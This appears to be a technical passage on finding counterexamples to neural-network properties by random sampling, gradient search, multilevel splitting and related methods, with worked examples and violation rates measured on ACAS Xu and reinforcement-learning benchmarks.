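### The success formula

Each sample misses with probability 1 − p. If the samples are independent, all N of them miss with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the search finds at least one counterexample with probability

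1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

For small p, this probability is very close to 1 − e^(−pN), where pN is the expected number of hits. With one expected hit, the search succeeds only 63 per cent of the time, because some runs get several hits and others get none.

To choose a budget, decide on an acceptable probability of failure, δ, and require (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

For small p, this is about 3/p samples for 95 per cent confidence and 4.6/p for 99 per cent.

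| Violation rate p | Success with 1,000 samples | Samples for 95% | Samples for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.996% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 63% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 9.5% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.000001 | 0.1% | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

A search of 1,000 random samples, the number used in NNV's cruise-control study, will almost always find a violation if one per cent of inputs are violations, but almost never if only one in a million are. Raising the chance of finding a violation from 95 to 99 per cent takes about 50 per cent more samples, whereas a tenfold drop in p, the fraction of inputs that are violations, takes ten times as many. Planning a search is therefore difficult mainly because p is unknown.

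The formula also assumes independent samples, but hit-and-run samples are correlated, so hits tend to cluster. If the points follow the intended distribution, the expected number of hits is still pN, but more runs find no violation than with independent samples.

The same formula can also bound p when no sample is a violation. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses it this way, choosing the sample size from the equation 1 − Rⁿ = α, which comes from a 1942 result by Wilks. With R = 1 − p, the left-hand side is the success probability above.

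Better analysis of the results cannot remove the dependence on 1/p. Birbil and Chi (2026), in *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*, study systems in which a trained model supplies the inputs to an optimisation program, but their theorem on sampling is general. It considers any procedure that tries to tell a violation rate of p from a rate of zero using M independent samples. If p is at most 1/2 and

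M < ln(1/(2δ)) / (2p),

no procedure can guarantee an error probability below δ in both cases.

The proof compares two violation rates, zero and p. If the rate is zero, no sample is a hit. If the rate is p, the probability of no hits is (1 − p)ᴹ, which is at least e^(−2pM) and therefore more than 2δ for such a small M. Since a run without hits looks the same in both cases, any rule for interpreting it will be wrong too often in one of them. For p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the theorem rules out sample sizes up to 1,151. The exact formula requires 2,995, so the theorem is looser by a factor of about 2.6, but both numbers grow in proportion to 1/p.

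The theorem holds for any input distribution, including one over small perturbations of a single input. A user can still switch to a different distribution, under which the same violations may be more common.

### The violation rate of the two-input network

For most networks p is unknown, but simple geometry gives it for y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) with x1 and x2 each between −1 and 1. Let g = 2 − T be the gap between the network's maximum of 2 and the threshold T, so that an input violates the property when y > 2 − g.

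In the right-hand triangle y = 2·x1, so the violations are the points with x1 > 1 − g/2. They form a strip along the right edge with area g − g²/4. In the top triangle y = x1 + x2, and the violations form a small triangle in the corner at (1, 1), with area g²/4. The bottom triangle contributes another g²/4 by symmetry, and the left-hand triangle contributes nothing because y is 0 there. The total is g + g²/4, and dividing by the area of the square gives

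p = (g + g²/4)/4.

| Threshold T | Gap g | Violation rate p | Success with 1,000 samples | Samples for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.0256 | nearly 100% | 116 |
| 1.98 | 0.02 | 0.005025 | 99.35% | 595 |
| 1.998 | 0.002 | 0.00050025 | 39% | 5,987 |
| 1.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.000025 | 2.5% | 119,825 |

All four properties are false. Exact star analysis takes the same amount of work to refute each one, but random simulation takes a thousand times as much work for the last row as for the first.

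This example is fairly favourable to random simulation because the network reaches its maximum along a whole edge, so when g is small, p shrinks only in proportion to g. Suppose instead that the network computed x1 + x2. Its maximum would still be 2, but only at the corner (1, 1). The violating region would be a triangle with area g²/2, and p would be g²/8. At g = 0.02 that is 0.00005, about a hundredth of its earlier value, and 1,000 samples would include a violation only 4.9 per cent of the time.

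### Why violations can be rare with many inputs

The corner gets smaller with more inputs. For the sum of five inputs, each between −1 and 1, a threshold 0.02 below the maximum gives a violation rate of about 8 × 10⁻¹³.

Even a very large gap does not help much when there are hundreds of inputs. Take d independent inputs, each uniform on [−1, 1], and the property that their sum is at most d/2, which is half its maximum. Counterexamples are easy to construct, such as setting every input to 1 or every input to 0.6. But in a random sample the positive and negative inputs mostly cancel, so the sum stays near zero.

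Hoeffding's inequality makes this precise. For independent variables with limited ranges, the probability that their sum exceeds its mean by at least t is at most exp(−2t²/R), where R is the sum of the squared widths of the ranges. Here t = d/2 and each range has width 2, so R = 4d and the bound is

exp(−2·(d/2)²/(4d)) = exp(−d/8).

The exact probability is 12.5 per cent for two inputs, 2.5 per cent for five and 0.25 per cent for ten. For 784 inputs, the number of pixels in a 28 by 28 image, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. A computer testing a billion samples per second since the Big Bang would have had less than one chance in 10¹⁵ of finding a violation.

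An image classifier can withstand random noise and still fail in the worst case. Suppose the correct label wins by a margin of 20, and raising any pixel by some amount lowers the margin by the same amount. If each of 784 pixels can change by up to ε, the worst possible change lowers the margin by 784ε, so a counterexample exists once ε exceeds about 0.0255. Random noise changes the margin by a standard deviation of only about 16ε. At ε = 0.1, nearly four times the size at which counterexamples appear, Hoeffding's inequality limits the violation rate to about 8 × 10⁻¹². Millions of noisy copies of the image would almost certainly all get the right label, although a search that followed the gradient would find a counterexample in one step.

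The relevant dimension is the number of inputs that affect the margin, which can be much smaller than the total number of inputs. If input i has weight wi, then d in the bound becomes (Σ|wi|)²/Σwi². This equals d when all the weights have the same size, and 5 when five weights have the same size and the rest are zero. A property of a large image that depends on only a few pixels can therefore be as easy to falsify as a property with only a few inputs.

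A ReLU network is only piecewise linear, but the same cancellation occurs wherever the margin is close to linear over the input set. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) measured how often uniform noise changed the label that a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons gave to an image, in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. On both handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), the rate fell smoothly as the noise shrank. When the noise was small, violations were too rare for even five billion direct samples to estimate their rate, so they used a method that approaches the violating region in stages.

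Their results also show that the number of inputs alone does not determine the violation rate. The colour photographs have about four times as many inputs as the digits, but a smaller perturbation reached the same rate. A network with many inputs can be easy to falsify if its margins are small. Even a network with few inputs can contain violations that sampling would practically never hit, especially if someone has hidden them deliberately.

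### Violation rates that researchers have measured

Computing p is harder than finding out whether it is zero. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) define the violation rate as the share of the input set that breaks the property, which is p under uniform sampling. They prove that counting these inputs is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of a logic formula. Computing p to plan a search would take far longer than the search itself, but measurements on benchmarks show what values to expect.

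The exact method uses a complete verifier to check whether a box contains a violation and whether it contains an input that satisfies the property. A box with no violations counts as safe, and a box with no satisfying inputs counts as violating. Otherwise the method cuts the box in half and repeats the checks on each half. This took more than three hours on networks with two inputs and 64 hidden neurons, and with five inputs it had not finished after 24 hours.

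Marzari and colleagues therefore built CountingProVe, which estimates the rate from one small part of the input set:

1. Sample the current box to find some violations.
2. Cut the box at their median, so that about half of the sampled violations lie on each side.
3. Keep one side, chosen at random, and discard the other.
4. Repeat until the remaining box is small enough for an exact count.
5. Scale the count back up, doubling it for each cut, and multiply by a safety factor of 2^(−β).

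The cuts may split the violations unevenly, but because the tool chooses a side at random, the scaled count is correct on average before the safety factor is applied. A single run therefore overestimates the true rate with probability at most 2^(−β). The tool takes the smallest result of t runs, which is too high only if all t runs are too high. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, the result is a valid lower bound with probability above 99 per cent. Applying the same method to the safe inputs gives an upper bound on the violation rate.

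CountingProVe computed lower bounds on the rate at which 34 ACAS Xu networks violate property 2, taking about four hours per network. The property concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the ownship, and requires that "clear of conflict" not have the highest score, which would make it the worst of the five advisories. For 32 of the networks, the lower bound was at least 0.10 per cent. If those bounds are right, 3,000 uniform samples would find a counterexample on any one of the 32 with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

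The other two intervals start at zero. One is for network N3,3, and the same paper also reports a proof that the property holds for this network, so its true violation rate is zero.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) computes bounds on p that hold with certainty. The method divides the input set into boxes and over-approximates the network's outputs on each. It adds a box's probability to a safe total if all these outputs are allowed, or to a violating total if all are forbidden. It then splits the remaining boxes and repeats the process. At any time, p lies between the violating total and one minus the safe total. In the two-input example with T = 1.98, cutting the square into quarters shows that the two left quarters are safe, so p is at most 0.5. Many more cuts would be needed to approach the true value of 0.005.

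They also list exact rates for three networks, which a counting tool called ProVe_SLR took 4.5 to 12.5 hours to compute. The table combines these with other measured rates. The last column applies the success formula to the measured rate, or to the lower end of the range where one is given.

| Network and property | Inputs | Method | Violation rate | Samples for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu N5,8, property 2 | 5 | exact count | 2.20% | about 135 |
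| ACAS Xu N4,3, property 2 | 5 | exact count | 1.43% | about 210 |
| ACAS Xu N4,9, property 2 | 5 | exact count | 0.15% | about 2,000 |
| ACAS Xu N2,7, property 2 | 5 | CountingProVe | 2.35–5.22% | about 130 |
| Robot navigation, collision-related properties | 17 | ProVe | 0.8–2.8% | about 370 |
| Grid-world agent, do not move into an adjacent obstacle | 8 | ProVe | 0.05–0.09% | about 6,000 |

The last two rows come from *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) by Corsi, Amir and colleagues, who trained networks by trial and error to control agents. Their tool ProVe also splits the input set into safe and violating boxes, down to a minimum size.

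Finding a violation can be much easier than measuring the violation rate. For network N4,9, the method of Boetius and colleagues had bounded the rate between a value that rounded to zero and 1.55 per cent after a minute, and between 0.08 and 0.29 per cent after an hour. Running the network on about 2,000 random inputs, which takes a fraction of a second, would probably have produced a counterexample.

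These rates probably overstate what a typical search will face. CountingProVe needs to sample violations in order to place its cuts well, and Corsi and colleagues found its estimates poor when the rate was below about one per cent. Rare violations are therefore less likely to appear in such tables. None of these papers gives a rate for the three networks that violate ACAS Xu property 3. (Marzari and colleagues state that property 3 holds on all 45 networks, which those three violations contradict.)

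Webb and colleagues tested rare cases using a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide, and 500 properties whose correct verdicts were already known. Of these, 172 were false. Ten billion uniform samples per property found counterexamples to 164 of the false properties (95 per cent) and missed the other eight. A search of that size has a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation that occurs at a rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so violations of most of the eight are probably rarer than that.

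### The violating region and the sampling distribution

p is the probability that the sampling distribution assigns to the violating region. For uniform sampling, this is the region's volume divided by the volume of the input set. The network and the property determine the violating region, but the user chooses the distribution, and changing it can affect p as much as changing the threshold.

In the two-input example with T = 1.98, p depends on how the user draws the inputs, even though the violating region stays the same. Uniform sampling gives p = 0.005, and 1,000 samples have a 99 per cent chance of finding a violation. If the user instead draws both inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, discarding points outside the square, most samples fall near the centre. p then drops to about 0.00005, and the chance of finding a violation in 1,000 samples falls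 to 5 per cent. If the user draws x1 uniformly between 0.9 and 1 and x2 as before, p rises to 0.1, and 29 samples are enough for 95 per cent confidence.

A distribution can also assign zero probability to a region that contains counterexamples. If the forbidden condition is y ≥ 2, the counterexamples all lie on the edge x1 = 1, which has no area, so a uniform draw from the square has zero probability of landing on it. Webb and colleagues note that this can also happen with their method.

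The grid-world agents of Corsi and colleagues are a more practical example. Each agent took about 120,000 actions in simulation without a collision, yet ProVe found that 0.05 to 0.09 per cent of the input domain was unsafe. Corsi and colleagues conclude that formal verification can find violations that extensive random sampling misses. The success formula suggests a narrower conclusion, that simulated runs can miss violations that uniform random sampling would almost certainly find. At a rate of 0.05 per cent, 120,000 independent uniform samples would produce about 60 hits on average, and the chance of none would be around 10⁻²⁶. Even if only a tenth of the actions were in situations the properties cover, the chance of no hits would be about 0.25 per cent.

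The likely explanation is that the simulated runs did not sample the input domain uniformly. An agent mostly visits the states its own behaviour leads to, and these apparently contained far fewer violations than the domain as a whole. When Corsi and colleagues started the agents near the violations ProVe had found, the agents collided in about 1 to 2 per cent of runs. Uniform sampling of the input domain would probably have exposed the problem too. Long simulations of normal operation instead measure how often the agent fails in use.

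Researchers sometimes measure the violation rate under a non-uniform distribution because it describes the expected inputs better. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, assume normally distributed inputs and bound the violation rate of ACAS Xu network N3,1 on property 2 between 2.8 and 7.7 per cent. The CountingProVe interval for the same network under uniform inputs is 1.62 to 4.98 per cent. The intervals overlap, so they do not show whether the distribution made a difference. The comparison is also uncertain because Li and colleagues describe property 2 differently, as a ban on choosing "clear of conflict". Anyone quoting a violation rate should state the distribution and the exact property.

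### Network size and the cost of a sample

The success formula does not include the number of neurons, so two networks with the same violation rate need the same number of samples. The larger network only takes longer to run.

On Webb and colleagues' 2018 hardware, ten billion samples of the small collision network took about three minutes, or 18 nanoseconds each. The image classifier with two layers of 256 neurons took about 0.24 microseconds per sample, and an image network with two million parameters took about 0.7 milliseconds. At a violation rate of one in a million, the three million samples needed for 95 per cent confidence would take about 0.05 seconds, 0.7 seconds and 36 minutes respectively. Random simulation is therefore practical on networks much too large for exact analysis, if violations are not too rare.

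Changing the size of a network can still change p, because retraining produces a different function with different violations. Corsi and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on the same tasks and kept only those that performed well. Between networks with two layers of 32 neurons and those with six layers of 256, the average violation rate rose from 0.09 to 0.20 per cent in the grid world and from 1.69 to 4.59 per cent in robot navigation. The larger networks therefore needed fewer than half as many samples for the same chance of finding a violation. However, each average covers only four networks, and the rates of the small navigation networks varied widely, so the trend may not hold elsewhere.

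## Better ways to choose the samples

Choosing samples better can raise the chance of finding a violation without taking more samples. Uniform sampling uses only the bounds of the input set, while other methods also use the network's outputs, its gradients, or the over-approximation that failed to prove the property. With most of these methods, the share of samples that violate the property no longer estimates the violation rate under uniform sampling.

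### Corners of the box

The simplest alternative is to sample random corners of the input region by setting each input to its lower or upper bound with probability one half. For example, a property might require five inputs between −1 and 1 to have a sum of at most 2.5, half the maximum. If k inputs are at 1 and the rest are at −1, the sum is 2k − 5, which exceeds 2.5 only when k is 4 or 5. This happens at 6 of the 32 corners, so 18.75 per cent of random corners are counterexamples, compared with 2.5 per cent of uniform samples. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a counterexample, the search needs 15 random corners or 117 uniform samples. It could also check all 32 corners.

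Corners work well here because linear and convex functions on a box always reach their maximum at a corner. A convex function is one whose graph never bends downwards. The two-input network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) is convex, and it returns 2 at the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1). Trying its four corners refutes y ≤ T for every T below 2, including T = 1.9999, where uniform sampling needs 119,825 samples for a 95 per cent chance of finding a counterexample.

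Corner sampling fails when the violations lie in the interior. A ReLU network can compute y = 2 − |x1| − |x2|, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). This function equals 2 at the centre of the square and 0 at every corner, so 0.5 per cent of uniform samples violate the property y ≤ 1.9, but no corner does.

A mixed draw guards against this by setting each input to one of its bounds with probability one half and otherwise drawing it uniformly. It also reaches edges that uniform sampling misses. In the two-input example, a quarter of mixed draws land on the edge x1 = 1. For a star set, maximising a random linear function of the weights gives a corner, but each draw requires solving a linear program.

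Sampling corners loses its advantage when there are many inputs. The property here is that the sum is at most half its maximum, and the table gives the probability that one draw violates it.

| Number of inputs | Uniform sample | Random corner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 18.75% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 5.5% |
| 784 | at most 3 × 10⁻⁴³ | at most 3 × 10⁻⁴³ |

The last row uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the same bound for both methods because it depends only on the widths of the ranges. Sampling corners makes each input's contribution larger, but positive and negative contributions still cancel.

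### Latin hypercube and Sobol points

Independent random points leave gaps and form clusters. Latin hypercube sampling spreads N points more evenly:

1. Divide the range of each input into N equal slices.
2. For each input, assign the slices to the N points in random order, so that each slice gets exactly one point.
3. Draw each coordinate uniformly within its slice.

In the two-input example with T = 1.98, every point with x1 above 0.99 is a counterexample. With 200 points, the top slice for x1 runs from 0.99 to 1, so one point is certain to violate the property. With 200 independent samples, the chance of finding a violation would be only 63 per cent. The guarantee holds because a single input decides the outcome. If a violation requires several inputs to be high at once, the method does not guarantee a point where they all are.

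A Sobol sequence is a fixed list of points, built from binary digits, whose successive blocks fill the box evenly. In one dimension it can begin 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.25, with one point in each quarter of the range. A search can add points to the sequence and keep the earlier ones, whereas for a Latin hypercube N must be chosen in advance. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses Sobol points to estimate averages over a model's inputs, because the estimates converge faster than with random points when the function is sufficiently regular. A test for violations is less regular, since its result changes abruptly from no to yes at the edge of the violating region.

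Spacing samples evenly cannot compensate for a tiny violation rate p. Each point in a Latin hypercube or a randomly shifted Sobol sequence is still uniformly distributed on its own, so the expected number of hits in N samples is still pN, and the probability of at least one hit cannot exceed pN. If pN is one in a million, that probability is at most one in a million, and independent sampling already comes very close to that limit. In the best case, even spacing reduces the number of samples needed for 95 per cent confidence from about 3/p to about 1/p.

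A realistic number of samples cannot fill a high-dimensional box. Cutting each of 784 inputs in half creates about 10²³⁶ smaller boxes, almost all of which will contain no sample. Some implementations also limit the number of inputs. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition tool SobolBox returns "unknown" above 21,201 inputs because its Sobol construction doesn't support more, and the competition includes an image classifier with about 150,000 inputs.

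### Local search and property-directed testing

The methods so far ignore how close each sample came to a violation. The margin measures this, with positive values for violations and negative values for misses. A simple local search uses it as follows:

1. Draw a few random points and start from the one with the largest margin.
2. Propose a nearby point, moving any input that leaves its range back to the bound.
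3. Run the network, and move to the new point if its margin is larger.
4. Shorten the step after repeated failures. Once the step is tiny, restart elsewhere.

Suppose T = 1.998 and the search starts at (0.4, −0.7), where y = 1.1. Raising x1 by 0.2 at a time gives y = 1.3, 1.6 and then 2, which is a violation. Only 0.05 per cent of uniform samples violate this property.

Each proposal requires one run of the network. When the network has many inputs, few random proposals point in a useful direction, so the search may need hundreds of them for one worthwhile move. It also stops at any peak below the threshold and has nothing to guide it where the output is flat, as in the left-hand triangle of the example, where y is always 0. Restarts help with both peaks and flat regions.

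An early version for neural networks came from Das, Mohalik and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*. Their tool, FFN, picks one output to maximise or minimise, depending on the property. For property 3 of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, it minimises the score for "clear of conflict". It then narrows the search box around good samples:

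1. Draw 150 uniform samples from the current box, and stop if one violates the property.
2. Label the samples with the best values of the chosen output "positive" and the rest "negative".
3. Pick one positive sample and one input variable at random.
4. For each negative sample, move that variable's lower or upper bound to a random value between the two samples, which cuts the negative sample out of the box.
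5. Repeat until every range is narrower than 10⁻⁶ or 60 seconds have passed.

Das, Mohalik and colleagues ran FFN on all ten properties and all 45 ACAS Xu networks. They compared its running times with those of two verifiers, nnenum and Neurify, on 43 violated instances where FFN succeeded in more than 90 of 100 runs. FFN was slower than nnenum on two instances and slower than Neurify on two others, but it was much faster on most of the rest, sometimes by a factor of 100.

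It is less clear that directing the search made the difference. FFN draws its first 150 samples uniformly, and on 25 of the 43 instances it needed fewer than 150 on average. For the three networks that violate property 3 and the three that violate property 4, it needed only one sample on average, so most inputs in those sets must be counterexamples.

The violation rates given earlier allow a direct comparison for some networks. If a network violates property 2 at rate p, uniform sampling takes 1/p samples on average to find the first violation.

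| Network | Violation rate | Uniform sampling, expected samples | FFN, average samples | FFN time | nnenum time | Neurify time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2,7 | 2.35–5.22% | 19–43 | 36 | 0.01 s | 0.8 s | 0.1 s |
| N5,8 | 2.20% | 45 | 48 | 0.01 s | 1 s | 0.07 s |
| N4,3 | 1.43% | 70 | 122 | 0.02 s | 0.8 s | 0.1 s |
| N4,9 | 0.15% | 667 | 2,650 | 0.6 s | 27 s | 55 s |

On N4,9, FFN used about four times as many samples as uniform sampling should need. Shrinking the box probably cut off the violating region in some runs, forcing the tool to restart. The objective may also have hurt, because FFN maximises only the score for "clear of conflict", while a violation requires that score to exceed the other four, which may rise with it. The margin avoids this problem because it compares all five scores. On these four networks, plain random sampling would have been about as fast as FFN or faster,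 so the directed search contributed little to the large speedup over the verifiers.

*BoxRL-NNV* (Das, 2025) combines Latin hypercube sampling with local optimisation. The tool draws 20 points per input, refines the most promising region with the L-BFGS-B optimiser, and uses the results to estimate the range of each output. On 50 ACAS Xu checks, it reported 15 violated, 15 unknown and 20 "holds". A "holds" verdict means only that the estimated ranges contain no violation, and at least two of these verdicts are wrong. The tool reported that property 2 holds on N4,1 and N5,1, but FFN found counterexamples on both networks in all 100 runs. The published pseudocode tests only the original samples for violations. Testing every point the optimiser visits would take almost no extra work.

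### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting is designed for very rare violations. It breaks one unlikely event into a series of more likely ones, each a little closer to a violation. The method dates from a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris on particle physics, and Webb and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in 2018:

1. Draw N samples from the chosen distribution and compute their margins.
2. Set a level that the best tenth of the samples reach, or zero if that is lower.
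3. Discard the samples below the level and replace them with copies of the rest.
4. Move each copy by M small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the input set or falls below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, where the surviving samples are on or over the boundary of the property.

Multiplying the surviving fractions gives an estimate of the violation rate. In the two-input example with T = 1.998, the ideal levels are easy to compute from the formula for p:

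| Output y above | Share of the previous level | Share of the whole square |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6336 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.9604 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1.9960 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1.9980 | 0.50025 | 0.00050025 |

With 1,000 points and ten steps per copy, splitting takes 31,000 runs of the network. Uniform sampling needs only 5,987 for a 95 per cent chance of a hit, so it is the better choice here. But the number of runs splitting needs grows with the number of levels, which is proportional to the logarithm of 1/p. At a violation rate of 10⁻¹², splitting with the same settings would take 111,000 runs, compared with about three trillion for uniform sampling, as long as ten steps are enough to spread the copies out.

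Webb and colleagues ran splitting on their collision-detection properties with 10,000 points and 1,000 steps per copy. It found counterexamples to all the false properties, including the eight that uniform sampling had missed, and returned a rate of zero for all the true ones. A typical run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for uniform sampling.

The settings matter more as violations become rarer. Keeping a tenth of the samples at each level worked well, while keeping a quarter or a half biased some estimates. Colour images needed more steps per copy than handwritten digits. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) warns that too few samples per level can make the estimate very inaccurate.

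The method can also follow the margin to a region with no violations. Suppose the output has a broad hill that peaks just below the threshold and a narrow spike that rises above it. If no early sample lands near the spike, all the copies climb the hill and the search never reaches a violation. When the property is true, the level never reaches zero, so Webb and colleagues stop once the estimated rate falls below a chosen minimum. The search can therefore miss violations rarer than that.

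Splitting also needs a numerical measure of how close each sample is to failure. *SCARCE* (2026) learns this measure from data for problems where experts cannot design one by hand, such as estimating how often users get a language model to break its safety policy. Properties written as inequalities on a network's outputs don't need a learned measure, because the margin by which a sample satisfies the inequalities already serves as one.

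### Projected gradient descent

A local search has to try directions until one improves the margin. The gradient gives such a direction without trial and error, since it contains the rate at which the margin changes with each input. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient, typically in about the time of one or two ordinary runs, even with thousands of inputs.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) with random restarts has five steps:

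1. Draw a random starting point in the input set.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin.
3. Move each input by a fixed step, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Project the point back into the input set. For a box, this means moving any input that has left its range to the nearest bound.
5. Run the network and stop if the property fails. Otherwise return to step 2, and after a set number of steps restart from a new random point.

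(The name refers to minimising a loss. Here the search maximises the margin, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.)

Take T = 1.998, the starting point (0.4, −0.7) and a step of 0.25. Only the second ReLU is active, so the gradient is (1, −1).

| Step | Point before projection | Point after projection | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | (0.4, −0.7) | 1.1 |
| 1 | (0.65, −0.95) | (0.65, −0.95) | 1.6 |
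| 2 | (0.9, −1.2) | (0.9, −1) | 1.9 |
| 3 | (1.15, −1.25) | (1, −1) | 2 |

The third step finds a violation. A search that starts at (−0.6, 0.2) cannot move, because both ReLUs are inactive there and the gradient is zero. The same is true throughout the left-hand triangle, which covers a quarter of the square. Searches that start in the other three triangles succeed, so the chance that five random starts all fail is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1 per cent.

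PGD has its greatest advantage over random sampling on images, where the effects of random pixel changes mostly cancel but a gradient step moves every pixel in the right direction. If the margin is close to linear and d inputs affect it equally, moving every input as far as allowed in the right direction changes the margin by √(3d) times its standard deviation under uniform noise. This ratio is about 4 for five inputs and 48 for 784 pixels.

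The steps must add up to enough distance to cross the input set, but very large steps can jump over a narrow violating region. For robustness, the margin depends on whichever wrong label is currently closest to winning, and another label may be easier to reach. Running a separate search for each wrong label avoids this problem but requires nine searches for a ten-class network. Projecting onto a star set also takes more computation, because finding the nearest permitted point usually requires solving a small optimisation problem.

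*On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification* (2025) notes that the fast gradient sign method, a one-step method related to PGD, searches in only one gradient direction, while a verifier can find violations elsewhere. PGD is less restricted because it recomputes the gradient after every step and starts from several points, but it can still miss a violating region that no gradient path leads to.

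The bigger problem is a network whose gradients carry no useful information. For example, Ladner and colleagues list the networks in the competition's traffic-sign benchmark as using the sign function. Its output jumps at zero and is flat everywhere else, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. A common remedy is to substitute the derivative of a smoother function during the search and test every candidate on the real network. If the user can only run the network, estimating the gradient takes one extra run per input value, or 784 for an image of a handwritten digit. Local search or splitting may then be a better choice.

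### Replaying the worst point of a failed proof

An over-approximation that fails to prove a property can still suggest where to look. Linear relaxation produces an upper bound of the form

y ≤ a1·x1 + … + ad·xd + b.

On a box, this bound is highest when each input with a positive coefficient is at its upper limit and each input with a negative coefficient is at its lower limit. The search runs the real network at that point. This takes only one run, because the relaxation has already computed the coefficients.

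In the two-input example, the bound y ≤ x1 + 2 reaches its maximum of 3 at x1 = 1. The coefficient of x2 is zero, so x2 can take any permitted value. The network returns only 2 at this point. With T = 1.998, this output is a real violation, found in a single run. With T = 2.5, the same run shows that the violation is spurious.

In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) build a verifier called DRG-BaB around this replay. They considered two other ways to choose the point. Linear programming would find the exact worst point of the relaxation, but it usually runs on CPUs and would slow down a verifier that handles thousands of sub-problems on a GPU. PGD is fast, but if it finds no violation, it does not show where the relaxation is too loose.

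When the replay shows that a violation is spurious, DRG-BaB uses the same point to choose which ReLU to split. Suppose one ReLU has inputs between −2 and 18 and another has inputs between −4 and 4. At the replayed point, their inputs are 8 and 0. The relaxation allows the first to output 9 instead of 8, and the second to output 2 instead of 0. The second ReLU's error is twice as large despite its narrower input range, so it is the better one to split if both affect the output equally.

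When the input region is a box, the replayed point can always be taken at a corner, so this method shares the weakness of corner sampling. For y = 2 − |x1| − |x2|, it would miss the peak at the centre. Starting PGD from the replayed point can help. Splitting the input box can also help, because the corners of the smaller boxes may lie inside the original one.

### Sampling where the proof is unfinished

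Splitting also shows where sampling is unnecessary, because no counterexample can lie in a part of the input set where the verifier has proved the property. If the unproved parts make up a fraction q of the original volume, sampling uniformly from them raises the violation rate from p to p/q.

In the two-input example with T = 1.98, the violation rate p is 0.005, so 95 per cent confidence requires 595 samples. Cutting the square into quarters proves the property on the left half. The violation rate on the remaining half is then twice as high, which reduces the samples needed to 297. Cutting the right half at x1 = 0.5 and relaxing each piece again gives a bound of about 1.67 where x1 is below 0.5, which proves the property there too. Only the quarter of the square with x1 above 0.5 remains, and it needs 148 samples.

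According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), the verifier α,β-CROWN first searches for counterexamples by running PGD from a large batch of starting points. If neither this search nor a quick relaxation settles whether the property holds, the verifier splits the input box and searches each sub-box separately, because counterexamples may be easier to find in a smaller region.

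Splitting the input box works best when the network has few inputs. For images, verifiers usually split on whether individual ReLUs are active, and the resulting regions are hard to sample directly. A search can still draw points from the original input set and check which ReLUs are active. Any point that violates the property is a counterexample, even if it falls outside the intended region.

### Random under-approximation

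Liang and colleagues' tool UR4NNV tests a whole set of reachable outputs at a time instead of a single one. It represents the input set as a polytope, the region spanned by a finite list of corner points, or vertices. Each round works as follows:

1. Apply the next layer's weights and constants to every vertex.
2. If a ReLU receives positive values at some vertices and negative values at others, choose the positive or negative side at random.
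3. Replace each vertex on the other side with a point where a line to a vertex on the chosen side crosses zero. If the chosen side is negative, set that coordinate to zero for all its vertices.
4. Continue to the output, and check whether the polytope contains a forbidden output.

The final polytope contains only outputs that the network can produce in exact arithmetic. Each round makes new random choices and explores a different part of the output set. A program can record the input that corresponds to each vertex to obtain a counterexample for replay.

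Liang and colleagues tested UR4NNV on 44 ACAS Xu tasks, with 20 attempts at each and a limit of one minute. It found violations in 39. Three over-approximation methods settled none of the 44, but a complete verifier showed that 43 of the properties were false, so those methods could have proved at most one. Plain sampling is a fairer comparison, and FFN had already found violations on 43 instances of the same benchmark, 38 of them in under a second on average. UR4NNV therefore has no clear advantage over testing single points.

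The random choices also matter a lot. In a test on ten of the falsified tasks, the basic version failed all 20 attempts on five of them. A version that always kept the positive side and processed the neurons in random order succeeded at least once on each of the ten. Always keeping the positive side makes some outputs unreachable, but the benefit seems to have outweighed that loss on these tasks.

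If no round finds a violation, UR4NNV draws some ordinary samples. If those also find no violation, it reports that the property holds with a "confidence level", the share of sampled outputs that its polytopes cover. This is not the probability that the property is true. For property 7 on network N1,9, the level was around 40 per cent, although that property is false.

Starting from all the vertices of the input box is practical for ACAS Xu, whose five inputs give a box with 32 vertices. A box with 784 inputs has about 10²³⁶ vertices, so for images the method would have to start from a polytope inside the input set with far fewer vertices.

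### Which sub-problem to examine first

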